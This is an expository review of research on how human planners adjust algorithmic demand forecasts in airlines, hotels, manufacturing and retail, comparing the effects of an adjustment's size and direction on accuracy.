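The best records of how airline analysts adjust forecasts come from *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. The paper uses two years of data from a large, unnamed US airline, covering nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes. The data include the airline's demand model, its analysts' adjustments, the resulting forecasts and the code that allocates seats to fares. The airline did not keep complete forecasting records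 for every flight because the data were so large.

The adjusted forecasts exceeded actual bookings by 15% on average. The excess was nearly 25% early in the last few months before departure and shrank to 8% close to departure. At 120 days out, the forecasts were too high for 79% of flights. The economists found this pattern on all routes, whether or not they were performing well. They compared expected with actual bookings at the prices on offer, a method that resembles the conditional measure of Fiig and colleagues.

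The analysts were compensating for simplifications in the airline's optimization software. It treats each flight separately and ignores customers who might switch to another of the airline's flights or to a competitor's. It also lumps all future demand into a single period, as if nobody would revisit the decision the next day. These simplifications tend to make it undervalue empty seats and so sell them too cheaply. When seats are plentiful, it offers the lowest fare the pricing department has filed.

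According to the airline's own demand model, that lowest fare was too low in 98% of cases. Demand at that price was inelastic, so a higher fare would have increased revenue despite losing some customers. For example, ten people might buy at $90 and nine at $110, which raises revenue from $900 to $990. The analysts could not change the optimizer or the fare list, but they could raise the forecast, which closes the cheap classes sooner. With the inflated forecasts, 38% of flights were priced too low by this test.

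Hortaçsu and colleagues describe seven kinds of adjustment. Analysts most often multiplied the forecasts for several routes and departure dates by the same factor. To measure how inflating the forecasts affected revenue, the economists simulated flights with the airline's real code and their own estimates of how customers behave. They scaled the forecasts by factors from 0.25 to 5, where 1 was the airline's current practice. Lowering the forecasts reduced revenue. Raising them could increase revenue, but by less than 1% and only at factors above 1.5.

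On this evidence, an airline that judged its analysts by accuracy alone would tell them to stop doing something that made money. The airline in the study tracks forecast bias as a performance measure. The economists suspect this is why analysts quickly cut back forecasts that were more than 50% too high, even though the simulations suggest somewhat higher forecasts would have earned slightly more.

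The revenue figures come from a simulation of routes on which no other airline flew nonstop. The simulation changed every forecast by the same factor, so it supports forecasting high in general, not an analyst's judgment about a particular flight. The economists also did not report how accurate the forecasts were before the analysts changed them, so their results give no figure for forecast value added.

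This result can be consistent with the proof by Fiig and colleagues that the most accurate forecast earns the most, because that proof assumes an optimizer that makes good use of the forecast, and this airline's did not. In a further simulation, limited to routes with at most two flights a day, Hortaçsu and colleagues replaced the software with one that planned ahead and allowed for substitution between flights, and gave it unbiased forecasts. Revenue was 14% higher than under current practice. They regard this as a benchmark rather than a proposal, because the calculation becomes unmanageable for an airline's whole network. But it shows that the problem lay in the optimizer. The analysts' inflation of the forecasts added no information about any flight, and a better optimizer would have made it unnecessary.

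### Adjustments in hotels

Hotels offer a cleaner comparison because Koupriouchina obtained system forecasts, changes made by analysts (usually called revenue managers in hotels) and actual occupancy. Her thesis contains three studies.

The first study used 2,043 sets of figures from a five-star hotel in the Netherlands, covering January 2011 to December 2012. Each set held the system forecast, the analyst's forecast and the actual occupancy. Koupriouchina applied seventeen error measures, which gave contradictory results (Leiden University, 2019). Someone who wants to show that adjustments help, or that they don't, therefore has a good chance of finding a measure that supports that view. Choosing and justifying a measure before looking at the results helps prevent this.

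The second study is far larger, with 20,081,973 forecasts for nights between March 2014 and April 2017. They came from 1,752 hotels in seven world regions, including city, resort, airport and casino properties. The third study covers only nights for which somebody changed a forecast at least once, and contains 228,649 adjustments from the same hotels. If the two counts are comparable, analysts changed roughly one forecast in 88.

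Many of these forecasts are for the same night or the same hotel, so they are not independent. Koupriouchina used multilevel regression, which accounts for this grouping.

System forecasts became more accurate as the night of the stay approached, which is expected because more bookings are already in by then. Analysts' early adjustments were associated with smaller improvements than their later ones. Perhaps analysts have little information that the software lacks when the stay is still months away.

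*Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts* (Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz, 2023), the published version of the second study, found that more frequent overrides were associated with better accuracy for group bookings and during special events, but worse accuracy for transient bookings. A group booking is typically ten or more rooms a night under a signed agreement, while transient guests book for themselves.

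A likely reason is the information analysts have. Suppose a company has reserved 60 rooms for a conference, and its organiser calls to say 45 will be enough, then later asks for 50. An analyst who changes the forecast after each call is adding facts that the software lacks. Transient demand comes from many separate people, and the software can estimate it fairly well from earlier bookings, so an analyst who changes that forecast five times may just be reacting to daily changes in bookings. Koupriouchina also reports an older study by Kimes (1999) of about 90 hotels in a North American chain. Group forecasts were more accurate in hotels that updated them more often in the month before arrival.

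These findings do not show that overriding a group forecast more often would improve it. Nobody assigned the overrides at random, and analysts may change a forecast often because they are receiving a lot of news. Requiring hotel staff to make five changes to every group forecast would not bring them any more news by telephone.

In the third study, adjustments improved group forecasts more than transient ones, and larger adjustments were associated with larger improvements. The effect varied by hotel, so the average across 1,752 hotels is a weak guide to the effect at any one.

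### Does the rule about size apply to airlines?

None of the airline findings above shows that small adjustments hurt and large ones help. Zeni measured the total revenue that analysts added. The summary of the study by Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville singles out critical flights, not large changes. Franses studied monthly revenue forecasts but did not have the model's original forecasts, so he could not measure the size of the adjustments. Hortaçsu and colleagues varied how much analysts inflated all forecasts together.

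The rule comes from studies of supply chains, such as the manufacturers and retailer in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Textbooks such as OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* present it as general advice, but applying it to an airline extends it to a different business.

The hotel results come closest to testing the rule in revenue management, and they support only half of it. Larger adjustments brought larger improvements, but this does not mean that small ones do harm. If changes of two rooms reduced the error by half a room on average and changes of 20 rooms reduced it by eight, improvement would rise with size even though the small changes helped. Some of the relationship is also arithmetic, since a change of two rooms can reduce the error by at most two rooms.

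The size of a change may also be a proxy for the error in the system forecast. Analysts probably make their biggest changes when that forecast is least accurate, and there is more to gain on those nights whoever makes the change. The size of a change depends partly on the software too. In *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, 57 experienced managers saw the same forecasts but changed them by different amounts depending on the design of the screen.

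The share of forecasts that people change is another reason for caution. They changed 75% on average in the supply-chain companies, but perhaps one in 88 in Koupriouchina's hotels. People who change most forecasts will probably make many small changes without much reason, while someone who changes very few has presumably noticed something, so even a small change may carry real information. A size cutoff that works for the supply-chain companies could therefore throw away the best adjustments in the hotels.

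The size of a change to an airline's forecast is also a poor guide to its effect. On a flight that will leave half empty, an analyst can raise the forecast of passengers paying $100 from 12 to 17, a 42% increase, and no customer sees a different fare if enough seats remain for everyone. On a nearly full flight, a change of one passenger determines whether the airline sells the last cheap ticket. Both kinds of flight are common. Among those that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, the median flight left 90% full, but one in twenty was no more than 36% full.

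An airline that wants a rule for reviewing adjustments would do better to start with how many seats each one affects. It can run the optimizer on the original and adjusted forecasts to see how many tickets the change would add to or remove from sale at each fare. The analyst's reason matters most when that number is large, even if the forecast changed only a little.

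## How the size and direction of an adjustment affect accuracy

The rule that small changes hurt and large ones help comes mainly from a study of four companies based in Britain. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the sales that followed. In three of the companies, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, and they more often moved it the wrong way. Later studies support the finding about direction more clearly than the one about size.

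### What the planners changed

The companies were a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. All four agreed their final forecasts in meetings of the kind described earlier. The working paper behind the study gives detailed figures, though they may differ from those in the 2009 article. In it, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, describe 66,068 forecasts from 2003 to 2005, each for one month or one week ahead:

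| Company | Forecasts | SKUs | Share that planners changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | 5,165 (monthly) | 213 | 63% |
| Food manufacturer | 2,360 (monthly) | 296 | 92% |
| Maker of cleaning products | 2,803 (monthly) | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 (weekly) | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 (weekly) | 592 | 8% |

Planners changed only 19% of the 60,000 forecasts in this research, although people often quote the figure as 75%. The retailer supplied more than four-fifths of the forecasts and changed about a tenth of them, while the three manufacturers changed roughly 75% on average. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, which Fildes and Goodwin wrote for practitioners, gives 75% as the average for the companies, and SAS's *Changing the paradigm for business forecasting (Part 9 of 12)* (2016) mistakenly applies it to all 60,000 forecasts.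 The findings about size and direction are therefore based on more than 12,000 changes.

### Raising a forecast and lowering one

The working paper compares the percentage error of the system forecast with that of the adjusted forecast. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of cases.

| Company and change | Number of changes | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
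|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Lowering the forecast improved accuracy in both kinds of company, by every measure. Raising it clearly reduced accuracy at the retailer. At the manufacturers, raising it increased the average error but lowered the median, which suggests that most increases did little harm and a few did a great deal. Percentage error exaggerates that harm, for the reason given earlier.

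Fildes and Goodwin calculated that the manufacturers' planners cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward changes would have raised this to more than 20 points. The working paper's figures reproduce the 3.6, since planners cut the error by an average of 20.3 points on the 3,392 forecasts they lowered and increased it by an average of 10.5 points on the 4,013 they raised. But the 20-point gain seems to apply only to the forecasts they lowered. Across all 7,405 changed forecasts, a ban would have cut the average error by about 9 points. It would also have blocked the increases that brought the median error down. Fildes and Goodwin thought a ban unrealistic for most companies, and advised planners to raise forecasts with more care and better market information.

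### Why increases did worse

The manufacturers' planners usually chose the right forecasts to raise. At the median, the system forecasts they raised went from 9.8% too low to 9.4% too high, so the planners corrected by about twice as much as needed. The forecasts they lowered went from 14% too high to 2.2% too low, so those corrections were close to the right size.

Fildes and colleagues found a similar pattern by fitting a model that predicts demand from the system forecast and the planner's change. For every 100 units that the manufacturers' planners added, demand was about 45 units higher than the system forecast. For every 100 they removed, it was about 99 lower. The earlier test for squared error requires at least 50, so the increases fell just short, while the cuts passed and were almost exactly the right size. At the retailer, the figures were 27 for increases and 62 for cuts.

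Some increases were in the wrong direction, because demand turned out lower than the system forecast. The manufacturers' planners moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 34% of their increases and 28% of their cuts. The retailer's planners did so in 51% of their increases and 21% of their cuts. At the manufacturers, a wrong increase added 44 points to the percentage error on average, while a wrong cut added 11. Some of that gap comes from dividing the error by low demand, but the median wrong increase still added twice as much error as the median wrong cut (22 points against 11).

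Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. They argue that planners expect too much from promotions and that colleagues in sales and marketing encourage them. They also checked whether planners had expected the right event in the wrong month. If so, one wrong change should rarely follow another. But when planners raised a forecast in the month after a wrong change, 43% of those increases were also wrong. Bad timing is therefore an unlikely cause, although nobody measured the planners' optimism directly.

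Another explanation for the retailer's increases is that its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, not how much customers would probably buy. If the most likely demand was 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would not run out. Such numbers are very poor forecasts but might still have been sensible stock decisions. However, the retailer had never worked out how much running out cost it or how much risk of running out to accept.

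Planners may do this without meaning to. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) gave 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a forecasting task and a service-level target, which is the intended chance that a shop won't run out of stock. Participants tended to forecast too high when the target was high, especially during promotions. An earlier experiment found the same tendency even when researchers told people to ignore the target and paid them for accuracy. A firm that wants extra stock should therefore add it after the forecast, so it can tell an optimistic planner from a cautious one.

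The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of cuts, because the working paper measures forecasts against sales and describes no correction for stock running out, which can hold sales below demand. Reserve stock would often prevent such shortages, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy between cuts and increases.

### Why larger changes did better

Fildes and colleagues measured the size of each adjustment as a percentage of the system forecast. They split each company's adjustments at the median size, separately for increases and cuts, and counted how often planners had chosen the right direction.

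| Company and change | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Small increases at the manufacturers improved accuracy only slightly more than half the time, and those at the retailer did so less often. Fildes and Goodwin explain that planners make large changes only when they have reliable information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Small changes may be habitual, or they may be hedges by planners who have information they don't trust.

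This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how reliable the planners' information was. They used the size of the change as a stand-in, assuming that planners make large changes only when they trust their information. Large changes more often went in the right direction, but the data don't show why.

Accuracy depends on the size of an adjustment as well as its direction. In the working paper, the adjusted forecasts became more biased as the changes grew.

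The evidence that small changes do harm is weaker than the rule suggests. The 2009 article reports that they often reduced accuracy, but the practitioner article includes a chart with a milder result, in which one manufacturer's changes are split into four equal groups by size. According to SAS's description of the chart, the two groups of larger changes tended to improve the forecast, especially when planners had lowered it, while small changes had almost no effect. Both descriptions can be true, because even if small changes make the forecast worse 45% of the time, each can alter the error by no more than its own size.

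### What happened when researchers blocked small changes

If small changes do harm, a firm could improve its forecasts by blocking them in the software. Fildes and colleagues tested this on roughly the last fifth of each company's data. They cancelled the smallest half of the changes, restoring the system forecasts, and recalculated the error.

Cancelling small cuts made the forecasts worse. The average error on forecasts that planners had lowered rose from 29.8% to 36.0% at the manufacturers and from 23.6% to 27.0% at the retailer. Most small cuts were in the right direction but not large enough, so cancelling them removed an improvement.

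The result for increases is more surprising. For the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners had raised, the average errors were:

- 32.3% with no increases at all
- 45.1% with only the larger half of the increases
- 42.5% with all of the increases

Only the larger increases raised the average error, and the smaller ones slightly reduced it. But the median error fell from 21.7% to 20.0% when the researchers cancelled the small increases. A few very bad large increases probably drove the average. At the retailer, cancelling small increases left the average almost unchanged (47.7% against 47.3%) and lowered the median from 41.8% to 35.6%.

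The researchers concluded that preventing small adjustments, whether upward or downward, is unlikely to improve accuracy. They still saw a reason to discourage them, because planners could use the time to find out whether their market news implies higher or lower demand. Freeing up that time is a good reason for a firm to limit small adjustments.

The software's methods were also far from the best practice of the time, and the companies had not tuned them. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a smaller average error than the system forecast. Planners who improve a poor forecast might not improve a good one, so the companies' results may overstate how much planners would improve forecasts today.

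### More companies, and large differences between them

*Forecast value added in demand planning*, the pooled analysis mentioned earlier, is the largest check on these findings across companies. Adjustments improved forecasts for only just over half of SKUs. Fildes and colleagues also confirmed that increases were more likely to make a forecast worse, while cuts typically improved it, particularly when they were large.

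The pooled results give less support to the claim that small changes reduce accuracy. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), a summary for practitioners that draws on six datasets, reported that smaller changes led to smaller differences in performance. It also found that about half of the adjusted forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the originals. Fildes and Goodwin also led the four-company study, and the pooled data may include those companies, so the results of the two may not be fully independent.

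Results vary widely around the average from company to company. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the pooled analysis, report that improvements in bias ranged from 37.5% to 77.5% across datasets, and improvements in forecast value added from 16.5% to 84.4%. These are most likely the shares of SKUs that improved, because the pooled analysis reports its main result that way. If so, planners improved accuracy for about one product in six in the worst dataset and about five in six in the best.

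A range that wide makes the pooled average of little use to any one firm. A manager who reads that adjustments help "just over half" of products might expect a small gain, when adjustments could be reducing accuracy on most of the firm's products. The variation may arise partly because three of the four companies tried to predict sales, while the fourth was partly planning stock. How often planners changed forecasts does not seem to explain the variation. The retailer's planners changed far fewer forecasts than the manufacturers' planners, yet their increases were much worse.

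### Planners who changed machine-learning forecasts

Most of the four companies' software forecast each product's sales from its own past sales, so planners had to add the effect of a promotion by hand. Newer systems may already account for promotions, prices and weather. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied planners who used such a system at a large European retailer. Their data cover 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day.

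Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Half of the changes improved the forecast, but on average the changes did not increase accuracy.

Large increases were more common than large cuts and were often inaccurate, while large cuts were generally more accurate. In KLU's example of a large increase, the planner's forecast is twice the system's. Managers who followed the rule that large changes help would have accepted those increases and worried about small changes instead.

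KLU explains that planners tended to overcompensate for effects such as weather or discounts that the system had already counted. Suppose a shop usually sells 25 tubs of ice cream on a Saturday and the system forecasts 40 because it expects hot weather. A planner who sees the same weather report and raises the forecast to 60 is right about the heat but counts it twice. With older software, the same increase might have helped. Large increases therefore probably become riskier as software improves, unless planners can see which events the system has allowed for.

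When the planners had information that was unavailable to the system, such as news of a local event or a competitor's action, the chance that their adjustments improved the forecast rose above 70%. The average effect of zero therefore combines helpful adjustments with harmful ones.

Khosrowabadi and colleagues found these patterns using random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They looked at which features of a product best predicted whether planners would change its forecast and whether the change would help. Price, freshness and discounts were the strongest predictors of whether planners made a change. The method does not establish causes, so it can't show that a discount led a planner to overestimate demand. The study also covers only one retailer and one software supplier. Some of the large increases may have been attempts to keep shelves full, as at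 the British retailer.

### Drug forecasts from 35 countries

Philip Hans Franses, who also studied KLM's forecasts, and Rianne Legerstee examined a different arrangement at the Dutch drug company Organon. Each month, headquarters sent statistical forecasts to local managers in 35 countries, who could change them freely. The data run from October 2004 to October 2006. Franses and Legerstee used the same database for a series of papers, so their findings are evidence about one company.

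The managers changed the software's forecast in about 90% of cases, raising it slightly more often than lowering it. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that these changes were largely predictable, and that a manager's earlier changes carried about three times as much weight in the prediction as the software's past errors. This pattern suggests habit, because news about a new competitor or a tax change would not arrive so regularly.

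An early report by Franses and Legerstee found that forecasts were about equally good with or without the managers' adjustments. In a later paper, *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), they concluded that the managers' forecasts were "equally good at best" and more often worse. The managers had some useful information but put too much weight on it.

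Managers' adjustments can contain useful information and still make forecasts less accurate. In a companion paper, *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2010) studied forecasts one to twelve months ahead. After correcting for the smaller samples at longer horizons, they found that the managers' contribution helped to explain sales in about half of the combinations of country and product category. Yet on average the managers' forecasts were less accurate than the software's at every horizon. This can happen when a manager rightly expects higher sales but adds 100 units although the news justifies only 30.

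Part of the managers' bonus depended on their forecasts for six months ahead. At that horizon they gave their own contribution the most weight relative to the software's, and their forecasts lost the most accuracy at around six or seven months, measured by squared error. The bonus may have encouraged them to interfere more where accuracy mattered most to them, but the evidence is thin because, measured by percentage error, the loss was greatest at about three or four months.

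Size is where the drug data seem to contradict the four-company study. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, found that managers who stayed closer to the software's forecasts had smaller errors. But the comparison is between managers, not between each manager and the software. Consider two countries:

| | Software's error | Manager's error | Gap between the two forecasts |
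|---|---|---|---|
| Country with steady sales | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Country with erratic sales | 80% | 50% | 60% |

The manager in the second country changed the software's forecast the most and improved it the most, but still had the larger error. The 2011 result therefore doesn't show that large changes are worse than small ones.

A large gap between a manager's forecast and the software's may not be an adjustment. In a survey of 42 of these managers, 22 said they did not use the software's forecast as an input, so their figures were separate forecasts. Those managers also tended to have the largest gaps. A firm that wants to judge its adjustments should first find out whether its planners look at the software's forecast.

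*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) offers a better test. It calculated how much weight each manager's forecast deserved when averaged with the software's. The managers whose forecasts deserved the most weight had more experience and made only modest changes to the software's forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that bigger changes are better, though it doesn't show that tiny ones help. In their study of horizons, Franses and Legerstee did not separate increases from cuts, so their results provide little evidence about direction.

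### How the rule should change

| Study | Sample | Results by size | Results by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fildes and colleagues (2009) | More than 60,000 forecasts, four companies | Larger changes helped more; smaller ones often hurt | Increases were much less likely to help |
| Fildes and colleagues (2006), working paper | More than 12,000 changes, same four companies | Larger changes more often went the right way; blocking the smallest half did not reliably help | Cuts helped; increases hurt at the retailer and gave mixed results at the manufacturers |
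| Fildes and colleagues (2025) | About 147,000 forecasts, six studies | Large cuts helped most | Increases were more likely to hurt |
| Khosrowabadi and colleagues | 30 million forecasts, one retailer, about 5% changed | Large increases were often inaccurate; large cuts were generally more accurate | Large increases were more common than large cuts |
| Franses and Legerstee | One drug company, 35 countries | Managers who departed modestly from the software earned the most weight | Not tested |

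The direction of an adjustment is a better guide than its size to whether it will improve the forecast. Cuts usually improve accuracy, and large cuts improve it most. Large increases need the closest check because they are often too big, and a few of them can cancel the gains from many good adjustments. Small adjustments in either direction make little difference, so discouraging them mainly saves time.

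Even this version of the rule depends on the company, but a firm can test it on its own records. It can sort past adjustments into small increases, large increases, small cuts and large cuts, then add up the error that each group removed or added, in units or in money. If large increases reduced error overall, the firm's planners probably have information that its software lacks, and a blanket limit on large increases would make its forecasts less accurate.

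## When knowledge of a specific event makes an adjustment better

The researchers who studied the four British companies thought that planners make large changes only when they have reliable information. If so, size matters only as a sign of what the planner knows, and a firm would do better to ask about the information itself. Three questions test whether an adjustment for a specific event is likely to help:

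1. Does the planner know something that the system lacks?
2. Does that fact affect demand for this product in this period?
3. Is the adjustment about the right size for the effect?

A planner can know about an event that isn't in the software and still not improve the forecast, because the adjustment is the wrong size. Suppose the system forecasts 1,000 boxes of a cereal for May, its usual monthly sales. The planner hears that a supermarket chain will feature the cereal, and nobody has entered the promotion in the software. Similar promotions raise sales by about 300 boxes, but the planner remembers one that went unusually well and adds 600. Demand turns out to be 1,300. The system forecast was 300 too low and the adjusted forecast was 300 too high, so forecast value added is zero. Adding 400 would have cut the error to 100. Adding 900 would have raised it to 600, double the error of the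 unadjusted forecast.

### News that may turn out to be wrong

Information can be relevant to demand and still be too unreliable to use. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, used probability calculations to show that even information that looks valuable sometimes cannot make a forecast more accurate. They studied a large process-industry company whose salespeople make the forecasts. Some customers have contracts, but these set only the maximum amount a customer may receive. Others send inquiries, which show an intention to buy but may not lead to an order.

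For example, a customer might ask about 400 extra units, and such inquiries might lead to an order 40% of the time. If the planner ignores the inquiry, the average absolute error from this source is 160 units (40% of 400). If the planner adds all 400, it rises to 240. Adding 160, the average outcome, gives 192. An adjustment can reduce the average absolute error only if the chance of an order is above 50%. However, adding 160 cuts the average squared error from 64,000 to 38,400. To decide whether planners should act on a kind of news, a firm therefore needs to know how often such news has proved true and which errors cost it most.

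Kerkkänen and Huiskonen conclude from earlier research that outside information helps most when it is highly reliable and concerns a dramatic change in demand. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue. A model may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every Friday, but fail in the week that person breaks a leg. They point out that nobody has defined how reliable the information must be or how dramatic the change.

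### Planners who knew about real promotions

Most company data show that a planner changed a forecast but not whether the planner was responding to a real event. *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) used a household products manufacturer's data, which marked every week in which a product was on promotion. The data covered 169 SKUs between October 2008 and July 2011. After the researchers removed weeks with zero sales or zero forecasts, 18,096 weekly forecasts remained, including 1,515 for promotion weeks.

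The company's software projected past sales forward and had no information about promotions, so the planners had something it lacked. They used it, raising the forecast in 82% of promotion weeks. They were also right about the direction. The system forecasts for those weeks were typically about 30% below actual sales. But after the planners' changes, the forecasts were typically 16% above actual sales, and the average absolute error rose from 1.15 to 1.34. (These errors are in standard deviations of each product's weekly sales, a measure of how much its sales normally vary.)

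The planners' mistake was the size of their changes. Increases of up to about three standard deviations improved the forecasts for promotion weeks, while larger ones made them worse. Most increases were below that level, but a few were close to ten standard deviations, and the losses from those outweighed the gains from the rest.

This is stronger evidence about adjustment size than the four-company study could provide, because the planners were responding to real promotions that the software had no record of, and the largest changes did worst. A very large increase did not indicate better information here. The planner may have had the same information and made a bigger mistake about its effect. Alternatively, the largest increases may have gone to the largest promotions, whose effects are probably hardest to predict. Trapero and colleagues could not check this because their data recorded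 whether a promotion ran but not its discount or advertising.

Planners did better when promotions ended. In weeks without a promotion, their cuts reduced the average error from 0.70 to 0.66. Software that projects past sales forward counts part of a promotion's high sales as a rise in normal demand, so its forecasts are too high afterwards. The researchers think the planners knew the promotion was over and brought the forecast back down. This leaves them less to estimate, because the product's sales before the promotion are a good guide to its sales afterwards.

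### Why people misjudge the effect of a promotion

An experiment by Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, shows how people make adjustments of the wrong size. They asked management students to forecast sales of 12 supermarket products that were about to go on promotion, and analysed the answers of 112 students. For each product, a student saw 24 periods of past sales, including one earlier promotion, and a system forecast that left promotions out. The researchers also told the students that promotions raised sales by 50% on average.

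The screen showed up to four written reasons why the coming promotion might do better or worse than usual. One was "Over £1m is being spent on the promotion, double the usual size". None of these reasons affected the simulated sales, so the best strategy was to add about 50% every time. The students' median increase was only 30%, even though their own estimates before the experiment had a median of 50%.

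The last promotion distracted the students. In the simulation, a promotion added 80 to 120 units to a baseline of about 200, but sales also varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 40 or 80 units. On the more variable products, a promotion that really raised sales by 50% could therefore easily look as if it had raised them by 90% or 10%. Yet when sales in the last promotion were 10% higher, the students' forecasts were nearly 3% higher. They seem to have started from the system forecast and moved part of the way towards the last promotion's sales, which would explain why they added too little.

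The written reasons also influenced the students' forecasts, which were about 10% lower when students saw four negative reasons than when they saw four positive ones. The reasons sounded relevant, but the students had no evidence of how much each one mattered. Some of the promotions behind the 50% average might also have had a large budget or a celebrity, in which case a forecaster who raised the estimate for a celebrity would count that effect twice. Rewarding students for accuracy made no significant difference.

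The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 executives and separated the two distractions. The executives were drawn to both, though their average increase was closer to 50% than the students'. Those in the group that saw reasons added 52% on average when the screen showed none. The experiment was too small to show how much experience helps.

In the laboratory, people added too little for promotions, whereas the manufacturer's planners added too much. Fildes and colleagues note that a small prize cannot reproduce the incentive to please a boss with a high forecast. The manufacturer's planners also agreed on their forecasts with sales and marketing staff, who may have wanted a high number. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which information people overweight than about whether they will forecast too high or too low. It also suggests that a firm needs to do more than show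 planners the average effect of past promotions, because the participants knew the average and still departed from it.

### When the software already includes the event

The manufacturer's software did not account for promotions, but many newer systems do. Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023), in *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, tested what difference this makes by giving some participants a system forecast that ignored promotions and others one that already included their expected effect. Participants also saw written statements about past and future promotions, but only some of the statements had predictive value.

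Participants paid most attention to the last promotion and the current system forecast and neglected the evidence from earlier promotions. Those whose system forecast already included the promotion tended to misinterpret the statements and adjust too much, which made their forecasts less accurate. Planners at the European retailer with machine-learning forecasts made the same mistake when they raised forecasts to account for weather and discounts that the system had already included.

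You can't detect this problem from a planner's written reason if it only names the event. Sroginis's thesis, *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (2021), describes a large British retailer of household and consumer goods whose software included promotions, holidays and other events. Planners left brief notes with their adjustments, and about 90% of the adjustments had notes that referred to promotions or special events, with terms such as "Xmas" or "Clearance". A manager who approved every adjustment whose note named an event would have approved nearly all of them, though the software already allowed for many of those events.

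Yet many of the changes helped. During promotions, the planners mostly cut the forecasts, typically by 50% to 70%. In a sample of 24 weeks, 69% of all cuts and 55% of all increases reduced the error, though some of the planners' misses were very large. One explanation is that planners had learned that the software overestimated demand during promotions. That knowledge is useful, but it concerns the software rather than the event, and correcting the model would use it better than changing thousands of forecasts by hand. The percentages are approximate because the retailer had not kept its system forecasts and Sroginis had to reconstruct them.

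### How often planners use outside information well

In their pooled analysis of six studies, however, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting demand.

This can be true even though adjustments at the European retailer had a better than 70% chance of helping when planners had information the system lacked. Suppose planners make 100 changes, 20 of them based on real news. If 70% of those 20 help and half of the other 80 do, only 54 of the 100 changes help. The changes based on real news barely raise the average because there are so few of them.

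Sroginis notes that studies of company data have mostly neglected planners' reasons for adjusting forecasts or covered them only briefly. Without recorded reasons, researchers have to infer what planners knew from patterns in the numbers, such as the size of a change. The pooled result is a good guide to what a firm should expect from its adjustments as a whole, but not to whether a planner should raise the forecast for a promotion that the customer has confirmed.

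### An experiment with new and established products

In all the company studies above, planners chose which forecasts to change, which is a weakness. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, avoided it with a field experiment at a multinational consumer goods company that was forecasting demand from one of China's largest online retailers. The company's software had six steps and already took in scheduled promotions and the retailer's own demand signals. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 SKUs to three groups for 50 weeks. Forecasters could not intervene for 873 SKUs, could intervene at two main steps for 746, and worked with the software at all six steps for 269. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience.

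The researchers compared forecasts made 2 and 13 weeks ahead. They also separated established products from new ones, which had been on sale for less than six months, and treated new products as the more uncertain. The table shows the average forecast errors:

| Product and horizon | No human involvement | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |
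| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |

People improved forecasts most for established products 13 weeks ahead, where involvement at all six steps halved the error. Two weeks ahead, limited involvement helped with established products, but full involvement was no better than none. For new products, full involvement more than doubled the error at both horizons, while involvement at two steps made no statistically significant difference.

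People did worst on new products, where the software had the least sales history. When a product has been on sale for only two months, the planner may have no more to go on than the software. A planner who knows that a customer has confirmed a promotion has a fact that the software may lack. If the product is established, the planner also knows its normal level of sales and can compare the next event with past ones. These results fit the view that people help when they have specific knowledge, and they count against calling in a person just because demand is hard to predict.

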